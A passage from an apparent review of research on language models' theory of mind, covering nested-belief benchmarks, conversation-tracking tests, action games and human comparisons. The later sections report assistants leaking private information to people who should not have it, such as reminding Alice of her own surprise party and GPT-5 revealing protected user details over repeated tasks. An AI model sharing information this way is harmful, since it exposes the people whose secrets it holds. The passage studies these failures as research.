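You et al. describe three ways in which layers of belief collapse like this. Two people may have learned about the object from the same event, as when everyone watches. Someone may leave the room, but nothing happens to the object while they are away. Or the story may state the nested belief, as in "Ann knew that Ben thought Cal had the key", so that one sentence settles several layers at once.

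### How deep the older tests go

You and colleagues worked out the effective order of the deepest questions in three widely used sets, all generated by computer programs that keep a log of who did what:

| Test | Layers in the wording | Questions | Mean effective order | Questions that need a different event for every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
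| Hi-ToM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests deeply nested beliefs. In its stories, five characters enter a room, move an object in turn and leave. In half the stories, some of them then lie to each other about where the object is. Each story comes with questions at every order from zero (where the object really is) to four (where one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks it is). In June 2023, GPT-4 got just under 60% of all the questions right, but it almost never got the questions at all five orders right for the same story.

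Three years later, *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of 100% on Hi-ToM with GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5. In its method, the model works out what the first person in the question saw, then what the second person saw according to the first, and so on. The method may well follow all four layers of a fourth-order question, but a perfect score on Hi-ToM can't show that it does. Only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions need four different events, and 89 need one or two. In 85% of them, the right answer is also the answer to a shorter version of the question or the object's real location. With four other models, the method averaged 54.9% on questions that You and colleagues wrote to require every layer.

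The published Hi-ToM file contains every question twice, in two prompt formats. For 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions, the two copies have different official answers, so some Hi-ToM scores depend on which copy a researcher used.

The statements used by Street and colleagues turn out to be shallower than their labels as well. Street and colleagues count the respondent's own state of mind as the first order, whereas psychologists who study children leave it out. By the children's count, the ice-cream story is second order, but Street and colleagues would call it third. They also count mental verbs that sit side by side, as in "Ann hopes for rain and Ben fears it", although neither of those is inside the other. You and colleagues recounted the layers and estimated the effective order:

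| Order according to Street and colleagues | Layers, leaving out the respondent | Mean effective order | People correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 96% | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.07 | 93% | 95% |
| 4 | 3 | 1.50 | 82% | 73% |
| 5 | 3–4 | 1.50 | 98% | 82% |
| 6 | 3–4 | 2.00 | 82% | 93% |

No statement had an effective order above three. For 10 of the 21 true statements with three or more layers, the story states the nested belief outright. The estimates are less certain than those for Hi-ToM because these stories have no log of events, so You and colleagues used a language model to identify the events.

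The recount may also explain why people did much better at fifth order than at fourth. Street and colleagues suggest that a new mental process might come into play at fifth order. But the fifth-order statements needed no more events than the fourth-order ones, so the dip at fourth order may just mean that a few of those 14 statements were confusing.

GPT-4 matched adults on these stories, which is good evidence that a 2023 model could judge what characters in a short story think and feel. The scores are poor evidence of whether GPT-4 or people can follow five nested beliefs, because almost nothing in the test required it.

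### Questions that need every layer

You et al. built a new test, HOPTOM, by deciding who would see what before writing any stories. They began with 10 plots involving events such as secret observation, lies, honest mistakes and late arrivals. Each plot has 10 variants with different names, places and objects, and each variant exists as a prose story and as a script. Every text has five "certified" questions, one at each order from first to fifth. They checked that a different event settles each layer of these questions. Every text also has four control questions, most of which have layers that collapse. Respondents write their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

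These are the percentages of certified questions answered correctly. The models' figures are for direct prompting, which means asking for the answer without letting the model write out any reasoning first:

| | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
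| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Mean of the four models | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| People, unable to reread the story | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

The models do much worse as layers are added, but not steadily. Claude and Gemini found second-order questions harder than third-order ones, as did the people, so something other than depth also makes these questions hard. Two of the models score slightly higher at fifth order. You et al. suggest this is because the deepest layer in certified questions depends on one of the earliest events, so a model that just names an early location will sometimes be right.

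Shortcuts can work even when the effective order is as high as possible. In the story about the key, someone who ignores Ann and Ben and considers only where Cal thinks the key is will also answer "drawer". That shortcut would fail if Cal had secretly watched the last move through a window, because Cal would then think the key was in the box, but the right answer would still be "drawer".

You et al. checked how much this matters for two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. On certified questions with at least two layers, the models scored 64% and 56% when a shortcut of this sort gave the right answer, but both scored only 10% when none did. So even the certified scores overstate how well at least these two models follow nested beliefs.

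Direct prompting understates what the larger models can do. Asking them to reason step by step raised the mean score to 39.3% at fourth order on the prose stories. With extended reasoning switched on, the mean was 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth, so the models still got about two in five questions wrong. The improvement suggests that much of the difficulty lies in doing several steps without writing anything down.

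The answer format also made a surprising difference. When You and colleagues offered seven options for the prose stories, Claude Opus 5.5's score across all questions, including controls, rose from 34.0% to 92.4%. They point out that a list of options can supply hints and let a model eliminate wrong answers. That explanation should apply to the other models too, but Gemini gained about ten points, GPT-6 Sol hardly changed and DeepSeek got worse. Whatever the reason, Claude's 16% on fourth-order questions is a poor guide to its ability.

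### Answering a shallower question

When the models get a nested question wrong, they often give the right answer to a shorter one. In the story about the key, this would mean answering "shelf", where Ann thinks Ben thinks the key is, and leaving Cal out. At fourth order, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen3's were of this kind. In most second-order errors, the model instead reported what the last person named in the question believed and ignored the person who was supposed to be thinking about that belief.

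You and colleagues tested which part of a story an answer depended on by blocking the model's access to one paragraph at a time and measuring how much the probability of its original answer fell. When the model answered correctly, its answer nearly always depended on the paragraph describing the event that settled the whole question. Hiding that paragraph divided the answer's probability by more than 100,000 on average, while hiding the paragraphs that settled shorter versions of the question had little effect.

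When the model had answered a shorter question instead, the pattern was reversed. Hiding the paragraph that settled the shorter question had the largest effect in 81% of cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen3, and hiding the one that settled the full question made almost no difference. The models had apparently used evidence from the wrong point in the story, rather than forgetting it or guessing at random. These experiments cover only two fairly small models, answering directly, so they don't show why the larger ones fail when they reason at length.

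### Letting a program do the search

A person trying to solve such a question might make notes on who saw each event and then search them. The HOPTRACE method (You et al.) is based on this approach. A language model reads the story once and writes a record of each relevant event. An ordinary computer program then uses the records to answer any question about nested beliefs.

Each record lists the object's location, the people whose own belief changed, and the people who knew about the event. For the key, the records would be roughly "drawer: Ann, Ben and Cal", "shelf: Ann and Ben" and "box: Ann". The records also show one-sided knowledge. If Cal watched the last move through the window, the third record would read "Cal → Ann", meaning that Cal knows Ann saw the move but Ann doesn't know that Cal did. The program takes each part of the question in turn, as in the table for the key, and searches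 all the records for the latest one that answers it.

On the prose stories, this raised the models' mean accuracy to 70.3% at fourth order and 81.0% at fifth, compared with 48.3% and 42.5% for the best alternative at each order. When the models could also reason at length while writing the records, mean accuracy was 83.2% and 85.8%. The approach also used few tokens, because the model had to read each story only once. The method of Lei and colleagues used about 39 times as many.

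You and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

- Listing only who was involved in an event, without recording who knew about whom, cost 23.5 percentage points.
- Looking up only what each person had seen, and stepping back in time from one person to the next, cost 39.9 points. This search can't tell whether Ann knows that Ben was watching.
- Having the language model search the records itself cost 20.4 points on average. GPT-6 Sol and Claude did nearly as well as the program, but the other two did far worse.

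In a smaller trial of 90 questions, the program answered 73.1% correctly when it used the models' records and all of them when it used correct records instead. All its errors on these questions came from records that were wrong about who had seen or heard what.

HOPTOM suits this method unusually well, because its stories were designed using the same kind of record and its right answers were defined by the same rule. The method also beat the alternatives on Hi-ToM, which other researchers wrote, averaging 84.9% against 73.3% for step-by-step reasoning, though its advantage was smaller than on HOPTOM. The method works only for definite beliefs about definite facts. Its records can't represent Ann being fairly sure that Ben suspects something, or guessing it from his expression.

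### How deep people can go

Psychologists have argued for decades about how many layers of nested belief an adult can follow, and the answer depends heavily on the test. The models' scores may therefore not show that they lack something people have.

Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall published the classic experiment in 1998. *The lazy mindreader* (van Duijn, 2016) describes how 77 people heard five stories and then answered questions about the characters' states of mind and about facts. Mistakes about states of mind rose steeply at the fifth layer, not counting the respondent, but mistakes about facts did not. Many researchers took this to be roughly the natural limit for adults.

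O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015), in *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*, argued that people can follow longer chains of mental states. They found serious faults in the older questions. Of 50 questions about mental states, 13 had a chain that broke into separate shorter ones and 7 could not be answered from the story. So they filmed four new stories with plots of up to seven layers, using actors in some films and a single narrator in others. After each story, the 66 students chose which of two further clips was consistent with it. They were right about 90% of the time and were hardly less accurate at seven layers than at one, though they became less confident.

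Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, doubted that people could really be following seven layers. They calculated how quickly the possibilities multiply. With A people, L places and R layers, the number of combinations is

A × L × (A × L − L)ᴿ⁻¹

The story about the key has three people and three places, which gives 9 possibilities at first order, 54 at second, 324 at third and 11,664 at fifth. Nobody has to consider them all, but there are so many that it was worth checking whether people had found an easier way to answer.

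Wilson and colleagues took a nine-layer true-or-false question from an earlier study and shortened it at every possible point, from either end. Of the 16 shorter versions, 14 had the same answer as the full question, so a person could follow only part of it and still be right. They found similar problems in more than half the questions from that study and another by O'Grady and colleagues. A later study by You and colleagues found much the same fault in tests of language models.

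Wilson and colleagues wrote new stories in which most of the shortcuts fail. In one, Peter leaves a drawing in a box and goes indoors. His sister Mary hides it behind a bush. While her back is turned, Mum, Dad and Gran see the wind blow it under the car. As people go in and out, they make one plan after another for the drawing without telling everybody. The question is where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks it is. Somebody who considered only where Gran thinks it is, or only where Dad thinks Gran thinks it is, would get two different wrong answers.

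Adults answered 80% of the older style of five-layer questions correctly, but only 17% of the new ones. Guessing among the seven options would give about 14%. A second group scored 15%. These people could reread the story while they answered, so poor memory doesn't fully explain the low scores.

Another group did much better, getting 45% of the five-layer questions right. They were promised £10 for a perfect score and encouraged to take their time and use pen and paper, and they answered the one-layer question first and then worked up to five. Wilson and colleagues changed all of this at once, so it isn't clear which changes helped. Still, some people can evidently follow five layers if they have a good reason to and work methodically.

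Part of the difficulty may be in the sentences themselves. In ten million words of spoken Dutch, Van Duijn found no sentence with four or more nested clauses about mental states. When several people's views matter, speakers tell a story about who found out what, and the listener follows it one step at a time. A person who is confused by "Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks" may easily follow the same situation in a film.

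### Whether people still do better

You and colleagues gave some of their certified questions to 20 people, who got 4 of 60 answers to the fourth-order ones right (6.7%), a lower score than any of the four main models got with direct prompting. But the people couldn't go back to the story, while a model has the whole text available as it answers. They also had to answer 27 questions about three complicated stories. They got only 58.3% of the first-order questions right, though these have the same form as asking where Maxi will look for his chocolate, which most six-year-olds can answer. Many of them had probably lost track of the events in the stories, apart from any trouble they had with nested beliefs.

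The experiments by Wilson and colleagues allow a fairer comparison because people had the text in front of them. On fifth-order questions, adults scored about 16% without special help and 45% with it. The four models tested by You and colleagues averaged 21.9% with direct prompting and 57.9% with extended reasoning, without any answer options to choose from. The stories were different, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they give no reason to think that adults are better than current models at deeply nested questions. The models may well be better, especially since You and colleagues didn't test the strongest ones available by the end of 2026.

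The comparison matters more for second-order questions, because keeping a secret often depends on what one person thinks another knows. The models averaged 44.6% on these questions with direct prompting and 62.0% with step-by-step reasoning, which is poor for a skill that children show in simpler stories by about the age of seven. But second-order questions about the complicated stories aren't easy for adults either. Even in the group that had help from Wilson and colleagues, a sizeable minority didn't answer them correctly.

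Settling this would require giving the same certified questions to models that can reason at length and to people who can reread the story, take notes and are rewarded for correct answers. Nobody seems to have made this comparison yet, so for now tracking deeply nested beliefs is a poor example of something people can do and machines can't.

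## Tracking who knows what in a group and acting on it

Keeping a surprise party secret from Dana mostly requires remembering who knows about it and choosing what to say to each person accordingly. A language model could lose track of who knows, or it could keep track and still act as if everyone knew.

### Conversations that people leave and rejoin

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) is a test built from 256 small-talk conversations in which people come and go. In one, Kailey steps out for a coffee, and the others talk about Linda's dog, a golden retriever, before she comes back. The model is given the whole transcript, including the dog's breed, and has to separate what the transcript contains from what Kailey knows.

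Kim and colleagues ask about each such fact in several ways:

- **Belief:** What breed does Kailey think the dog is? The model answers once in its own words and once by choosing between two options.
- **Answerability:** Who could correctly say what breed the dog is? The model lists the names, and also answers yes or no for each person.
- **Information access:** The question states that the dog is a golden retriever and asks who knows this, again as a list and person by person.

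All of these questions depend on who was there when the group discussed the dog, so anyone who kept track of this should answer them all correctly. Kim and colleagues use the term "illusory" theory of mind for a model that answers some correctly and fails others. Their strict score is the percentage of question sets answered without a mistake. It excludes the free-form question, which they didn't ask people.

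In 2023, GPT-4 chose the right option on 73.3% of the two-option belief questions, but its strict score was 12.3%. Asking it to reason step by step raised the strict score to 26.6%, compared with 87.5% for the computer science students who served as the human comparison. When GPT-4 read the full conversation instead of just the relevant part, its strict score without step-by-step reasoning fell to 4.5%.

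A much smaller model, Flan-T5-XL, reached 53.7% after training on FANToM conversations about other topics, and was about as accurate as people on the two-option question. From this training, it learned to handle the separate question formats better than it learned to give consistent answers.

### The 2026 rerun

Newer models do far better. In a 2026 rerun on a sample of 174 of the 870 question sets, GPT-5.5 got a strict score of 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. The models were still worse at listing everyone who knew something than at choosing between two statements of one person's belief, while the students had been about equally good at both.

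The twenty-point gap between GPT-5.5 and people is a loose estimate. The human figure comes from 11 student volunteers who answered 32 sets of questions, one person per set, and got 28 entirely right. With so few sets, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 95%. The students also had fewer chances to make a mistake, because Kim and colleagues thought it redundant to ask them the yes-or-no questions after the lists. A model had to get those right too, for every person in the conversation. There is probably still a gap, but it may be a good deal smaller than twenty points.

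The improvement since 2023 is also hard to measure exactly, because the grading changed. The original graders were simple programs that looked for words such as "yes" or "knows" and measured how closely a free-form answer resembled each of the two possible beliefs. A small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, graded the rerun. It should misread fewer answers but may also be more lenient. The change in grading could explain part of the rise from 12.3%, though surely not most of it.

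The newer models made two opposite kinds of mistake. Sometimes a model assumed that a latecomer knew everything said before he arrived. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in a village in Ecuador, and Nathaniel joins afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as knowing about it, apparently because Josue had told "the group".

In other cases a model was too cautious. Cash was present when Tatianna explained how she had used her own difficulties to help others, and he heard someone else praise her for it. GPT-5.5 still didn't attribute the corresponding belief to him without an explicit statement. This kind of caution lowers scores on the list questions, where leaving out one person makes the whole answer wrong.

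Kim and colleagues had found signs of the same trade-off in 2023. Models mostly erred by listing people who didn't know the information, and step-by-step reasoning reduced that error but made most models leave out more people who did. The strict score counts both errors equally, but for a friend guarding a secret, the first is much worse because it means speaking freely to someone who hasn't heard it. The second mostly leads to repeating things people already know.

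Some of the remaining errors come from flawed test questions. In one conversation, Collin describes a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the official answer, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition, because she wasn't there when he described it. A model answered that he believes she does know, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena, and this answer is at least as good. Annotators had already removed about 8.6% of the original question sets as faulty, but a few faulty ones apparently remain.

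The FANToM test is easy in one respect, because people in it announce that they are leaving and say hello when they return. At a real party, guests move in and out of earshot without saying so, and others have to keep track of who heard what without a transcript.

### Writing down what each person believes

Even a strict score covers only the questions a test asks. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) replaces the questions with a writing task. A model reads one of 895 short stories and lists the relevant facts, what each character believes about them, and what the characters believe about each other's beliefs. A reference list has about 25 such statements per story.

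The score, called F₁, combines the fraction P of the model's statements that match the reference list with the fraction R of the reference list that the model recovered:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

If 60% of a model's statements match and it recovers half the list, its score is about 55%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.6%.

That number is an unreliable measure of the share of beliefs the model understood. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and it scored only 73% against human lists on 21 stories that people had annotated. GPT-5 judged which statements matched, and scores rose by 14 to 19 points when Bawatneh and colleagues used Llama 3.3 instead. They report no human score, and people asked to write out every relevant belief in a story would surely leave some out.

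Models recovered plain facts about the story more reliably than beliefs, so they had more trouble when they had to assign a fact to a particular person. In a second task, they received the reference statements and labelled each one in seven ways, including whether it was true, how the character had come to believe it, and whether the information was private, shared or public. Models got this last label right only 56–75% of the time, which made it one of their weakest, and most of them had particular trouble with "shared".

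The best overall labelling score, 86%, is high partly because some labels are easy to guess. For example, about 92% of the statements are labelled "neutral" for context.

Bawatneh and colleagues also compared the models' lists of beliefs with their answers to ordinary test questions about the same stories. Gemma 3 27B came second at writing out beliefs and last of nine models at answering the questions. Conversely, some models answered every question about a story correctly but listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while she was away. Such a model might pass a false-belief test and still tell Dana's neighbour about the party.

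### What somebody used to believe

People also change their minds, and their old beliefs can still matter. After a friend tells Leo that Dana knows nothing about the party, the friend needs to remember that Leo thought she knew, because he may have told other people so.

Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, tested six models on conversations in which someone's belief changes at a planned point. In one, Alex assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings and then learns that it needs 24 hours' notice. The models chose among four options, so guessing would score 25%. On average, they identified the new belief 63.9% of the time and when it had changed 67.5% of the time. They identified the earlier belief only 27.7% of the time.

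Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.1% on the earlier beliefs. A model that had forgotten them would guess and score about 25%, so something must have drawn it to a wrong answer, most likely the newer belief, which can appear among the options. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to recency bias in people, whose judgements lean towards whatever they heard last.

It isn't clear how far this applies to current models. The six models tested were small or old by 2026, and the strongest, Llama 3.3 70B, got 40.9% of the earlier beliefs right. Other language models wrote the conversations, and Nguyen and colleagues have not yet tested people on them. I expect a model that reasons before answering to do much better, because it can reread the full transcript instead of relying on memory.

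### Predicting a move and answering it

All of these tests measure how well a model can describe what people know or believe. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue that the tests leave out the ability that matters, which is adapting one's own behaviour to what others will do. They call this "functional" theory of mind, and they call the ability to predict what others will do "literal" theory of mind. Testers can usually assume that a person who can make such predictions will act on them, but Riemer and colleagues think this assumption isn't safe for language models.

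Their simplest example is a game of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays the same move 100 times in a row. They measure literal theory of mind by how often the model predicts that move. For functional theory of mind they use regret, which is how much worse the model does than the best possible player. If r*ₜ is what the best player would earn in round t and rₜ is what the model earned, the regret per round over T rounds is

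(1/T) × [(r*₁ − r₁) + … + (r*_T − r_T)]

A win scores 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player who always makes the winning move has a regret of 0, and one who chooses at random has a regret of about 1.

Llama 2 70B predicted 96.8% of its opponent's moves. If it had played the winning reply to each prediction, its regret would have been about 0.05 per round. Its actual regret was 0.97, about the same as choosing at random. A simple program that kept a table of past results had a regret of 0.08.

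Random play is the safest strategy against an unknown and clever opponent, but that is a weak defense of the model after fifty identical moves. A better objection is that the predictions were hardly about a mind at all. A model trained to continue text will naturally continue "rock, rock, rock" with "rock", and it can do so without any idea that somebody is playing.

The failure to respond may not have been a theory of mind failure either. Riemer and colleagues told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, the opponent's actual next move, so it didn't have to predict it, and its regret was still 0.24. They attributed much of the difficulty to reasoning over a long record of play.

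A small version of DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason, nearly always found the winning reply to a fixed opponent (a regret of 0.07), even though it predicted only 63.7% of the opponent's moves. When the opponent adapted to its moves, the model's regret rose to 0.91. Riemer and colleagues didn't test people on these games. In Sohail and colleagues' inspection game, where the opponent also adapted, GPT-5 did about as well as people, so the newest models have probably closed much of this gap.

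Researchers still use the distinction, although the models that prompted it have been superseded. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses it as a "knowing-doing gap", and *EnactToM* (2026) is a benchmark of functional theory of mind for embodied agents.

### Mary and the mouldy crisps

The gap also appears outside games, in everyday stories. For *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models and had people check each one. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The three questions are whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and whether, given that she paid, that was reasonable. Each has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

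| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

People answered the questions for 50 of the stories and stayed fairly accurate on all three, with a much smaller drop than the models.

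The scores below 50% mean that models usually judged Mary as if she had known about the mould. The same mistake could matter outside the laboratory. Gu and colleagues imagine an AI judge deciding the case of a woman whose husband died after eating contaminated carrots she had packed for his lunch. Whether she is to blame depends almost entirely on whether she knew the carrots were contaminated.

The high scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because the character in every SimpleToM story is unaware of the problem, so a system that always answered "no" would score 100%. A fair test would also include stories in which Mary has looked inside the can, since models can do poorly when a character's belief is true, as o1-preview did. Part of the gap between knowing and applying may therefore arise because the first question has a predictable answer and the other two don't.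 But that can't be the whole explanation, since reminding models of their first answer helped a great deal. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 67.0% to 96.9% on what the character would do, and from 24.9% to 84.1% on whether the behavior was reasonable.

Telling models to think step by step helped much less, because they often reasoned about the wrong thing. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would put safety first and call animal control, without considering whether he knew about the snake. When Gu and colleagues also told three models to think about what each person is or isn't aware of, the models scored between 78% and 87% on the last question. The models were therefore able to take people's awareness into account, but needed to be told that it was relevant.

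Knowing what is relevant also includes knowing what to ask. Jared Moore and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a persuasion task called MindGames. The player has to get a target to choose a particular proposal by deciding which facts to reveal, and the right facts depend on what the target already knows and wants. When players had to find out what the target knew and wanted, people scored 11% higher than o1-preview. The model did better than people when this information was given at the start. Moore and colleagues suggest that people know to ask about preferences, while the model was good at planning but often didn't ask. The targets were computer programs, so the result doesn't show how well a model would persuade a real person.

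### When telling costs points

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, set up a game that distinguishes these possibilities more clearly. The player and a teammate, B, compete against C and D. The player reads a description of a room in which people put objects into containers, move them, and come and go. The player may then tell or ask someone what is in a container, losing half a point, or pass without losing any points. Finally, one person has to name the contents of a container, and a right answer earns that person's team a point.

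The player has to act on what B believes without being asked about it. If B left the room before somebody swapped the apple for a ball, the player should tell B about the swap. If B's belief is already correct, the player should pass and save the half point.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 and 10 people. The people did well on every task, but they came from online groups about AI alignment and were probably more attentive than most, so Ackerman used their results only to show that the game was clear and playable.

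Without written reasoning, every model older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, but the most recent ones matched the human participants on tasks about what others knew. With reasoning, the best models were almost perfect.

Ackerman then asked six of the more capable models direct questions about the same scenes, again without reasoning. They correctly identified B's false belief 99.7% of the time. In the game, these six and one similar model chose the right action only 64.3% of the time when it depended on whether B's belief was true or false. Always making the same choice would have scored 50%. When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, they scored 97.4%. So these models could work out what B believed, and could act on that belief when it was given to them, but often failed when they had to do both in one step.

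This is stronger evidence than SimpleToM's because B is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so no single answer is always correct. It also suggests that reasoning helps so much because it lets a model write the list for itself.

One failure was about the player's own knowledge. Suppose the player sees an apple go into a box and then leaves while the others stay. Someone may then have moved the apple, so the player should ask B. Models that couldn't reason first, even recent ones, almost never did noticeably better than chance. They acted as though they had seen everything, much as Opus 4.8 did on Nathaniel's behalf. An assistant that joins a meeting halfway through could make the same mistake. Ackerman notes that children seem to develop a similar awareness of their own ignorance only after age five.

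### Telling the wrong person

The models' most common mistake in Ackerman's game was sharing information when they shouldn't have. Without reasoning, they tended to inform whoever was about to answer, even if that person already knew or was on the other team. Claude Opus 4.6 gave up half a point to tell B that there was an orange in the bag, although B had watched it go in. With reasoning switched on, it took this into account and passed.

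The penalty for this in a game is half a point. It could do much more harm in an assistant that handles people's email and meetings, because the assistant holds information from many people, and a helpful reply to one of them can reveal something about another.

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, a 2023 paper by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, introduced ConfAIde, the first well-known test of whether AI systems can track who knows what in a group and act on it. The benchmark starts with simple questions about how sensitive a piece of information is and ends with meetings in which some of what people say should not reach everyone. In one example, an assistant draws up a to-do list for Alice after a meeting and reminds her to attend her own surprise birthday party. In situations where people would have kept information private, GPT-4 revealed it 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57% of the time.

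Those models are long out of date, but newer ones still leak private information. *CIMemories* (2025) tested assistants that remember details about their users, with more than 100 details recorded for each invented user. A detail that one task required, such as a diagnosis in a letter to a doctor, might be inappropriate to share in another. GPT-5 leaked only 0.1% of the protected details after a single task. The figure rose to 9.6% after 40 tasks, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times, because the model leaked different details on different runs. A low error rate per message therefore gives little protection to someone whose assistant sends messages all day, since one leak is enough to reveal a secret.

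An assistant can leak information for different reasons. The assistant that reminds Alice about her party has failed to apply what it knows about who was meant to hear, a mistake that theory of mind helps prevent. An assistant that mentions a diagnosis to a landlord may know that the landlord hasn't heard of it and still misjudge whether he should, which is a mistake about social rules.

The reminders in SimpleToM and the lists in Ackerman's game suggest that a simple remedy could help with the first kind: having the assistant write down who knows what before it sends anything. The second kind looks harder to fix with instructions. CIMemories found that when models were told to be careful about privacy, they tended to share everything or nothing instead of deciding case by case.

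## How models trained on text come to track beliefs

Psychologists have long asked how much of children's understanding of belief comes from hearing people talk. Language models can help answer this because they learn mostly by predicting text. Children also see faces, play with other people and may be born with some relevant ability. If a model can learn to track beliefs without any of these, none of them is strictly necessary.

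### The same stories for people and models

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, gave the same newly written stories to people and to GPT-3. In one, Sean puts a book in a box, and Anna moves it to a basket, either while he watches or while he is out. Sean then comes back for the book, and the story ends with an unfinished sentence, either "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". People typed the next word, and GPT-3's answer was whichever location it gave the higher probability. Each of the 12 plots had 16 versions, balanced so that always naming the first or last location mentioned would not work.

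GPT-3 was right 74.5% of the time and people 82.7%. The human figure excludes more than 500 of the 1,156 participants, most of whom had failed simple questions about where the object really was. When everyone who named one of the two locations is included, people scored 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3. Many of the excluded participants were probably not paying attention, so the higher figure is fairer, but people's lead over GPT-3 depends on leaving them out.

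OpenAI had also trained this version of GPT-3 to follow instructions, so it had learned from more than plain text. On a slightly different measure, it scored 73.4%, while the version without the extra training scored 60.4%.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, repeated the test on 41 models that anyone can download. Only 14 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The average score was 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%, and the best was again 74.5%. One of the best-scoring models, OLMo 2 13B, did about as well before its instruction training as after it, so predicting text can be enough to reach that level. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a gain of about eight percentage points, but seven larger models, most with about 70 billion parameters, scored anywhere from 57.8% to 73.4%, so size alone did not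 determine the score.

Trott and colleagues also tested how much of people's behaviour the models could account for. For every model, knowing whether Sean had seen the move still greatly improved predictions of people's answers, even after the model's probabilities were taken into account. Whether Sean saw the move also changed people's answers more than it changed any model's. The best model's probabilities explained only 26% of the variation in people's answers from one passage to another.

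These results count against the strongest form of the claim that data alone isn't enough, because a learner given only text did become somewhat sensitive to beliefs. They don't settle whether text is enough to match people. If a model follows Sean's knowledge less closely than people do, his knowledge will always explain something in people's answers that the model doesn't. That gap may therefore mean only that these models did worse, not that people use something text can't supply. The sample also left out the strongest commercial models, and a high score from one would be hard to interpret because their developers train them on much more than ordinary text.

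GPT-3 also had far more language to learn from than any child, about 2,000 times as much as a ten-year-old has heard.

### When the ability appears, and the word "thinks"

The developers of OLMo 2 and the older Pythia models published copies saved at many points during training. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) used these copies in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* to see when models began to pass the test. The Pythia models, which had trained on roughly a tenth as much text as OLMo 2, stayed at chance at every size. The smallest OLMo 2 model also stayed at chance, despite having trained on more text. Only the larger OLMo 2 models improved, and only late in training. They usually learned where things were in a story before they learned where a character would look for them, as one would expect if the second ability depends on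 the first.

An average score hides how these models were answering. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, used the same 192 passages, after checking that none of them was in OLMo 2's training data. These are the percentages correct at the end of the text-prediction stage:

| Parameters | Character missed the move, "goes to get" | Character missed the move, "thinks" | Character saw the move, "goes to get" | Character saw the move, "thinks" |
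|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

After the word "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model nearly always named the old location, whether or not the character had watched the object move, so its 94% score is hardly evidence of belief tracking. The best evidence in the table is the 32-billion-parameter model's 83% and 75% on the "goes to get" sentences, because a model following a fixed habit would not score well on both.

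The habit probably comes from how people use the word "thinks". Somebody who knew that the book was in the basket would usually say that Sean "knows" it is there, so "thinks" suggests that he may be wrong. People show the same bias on these passages, about as strongly as the typical model does. People could therefore have learned it from text, though they may have acquired it in some other way.

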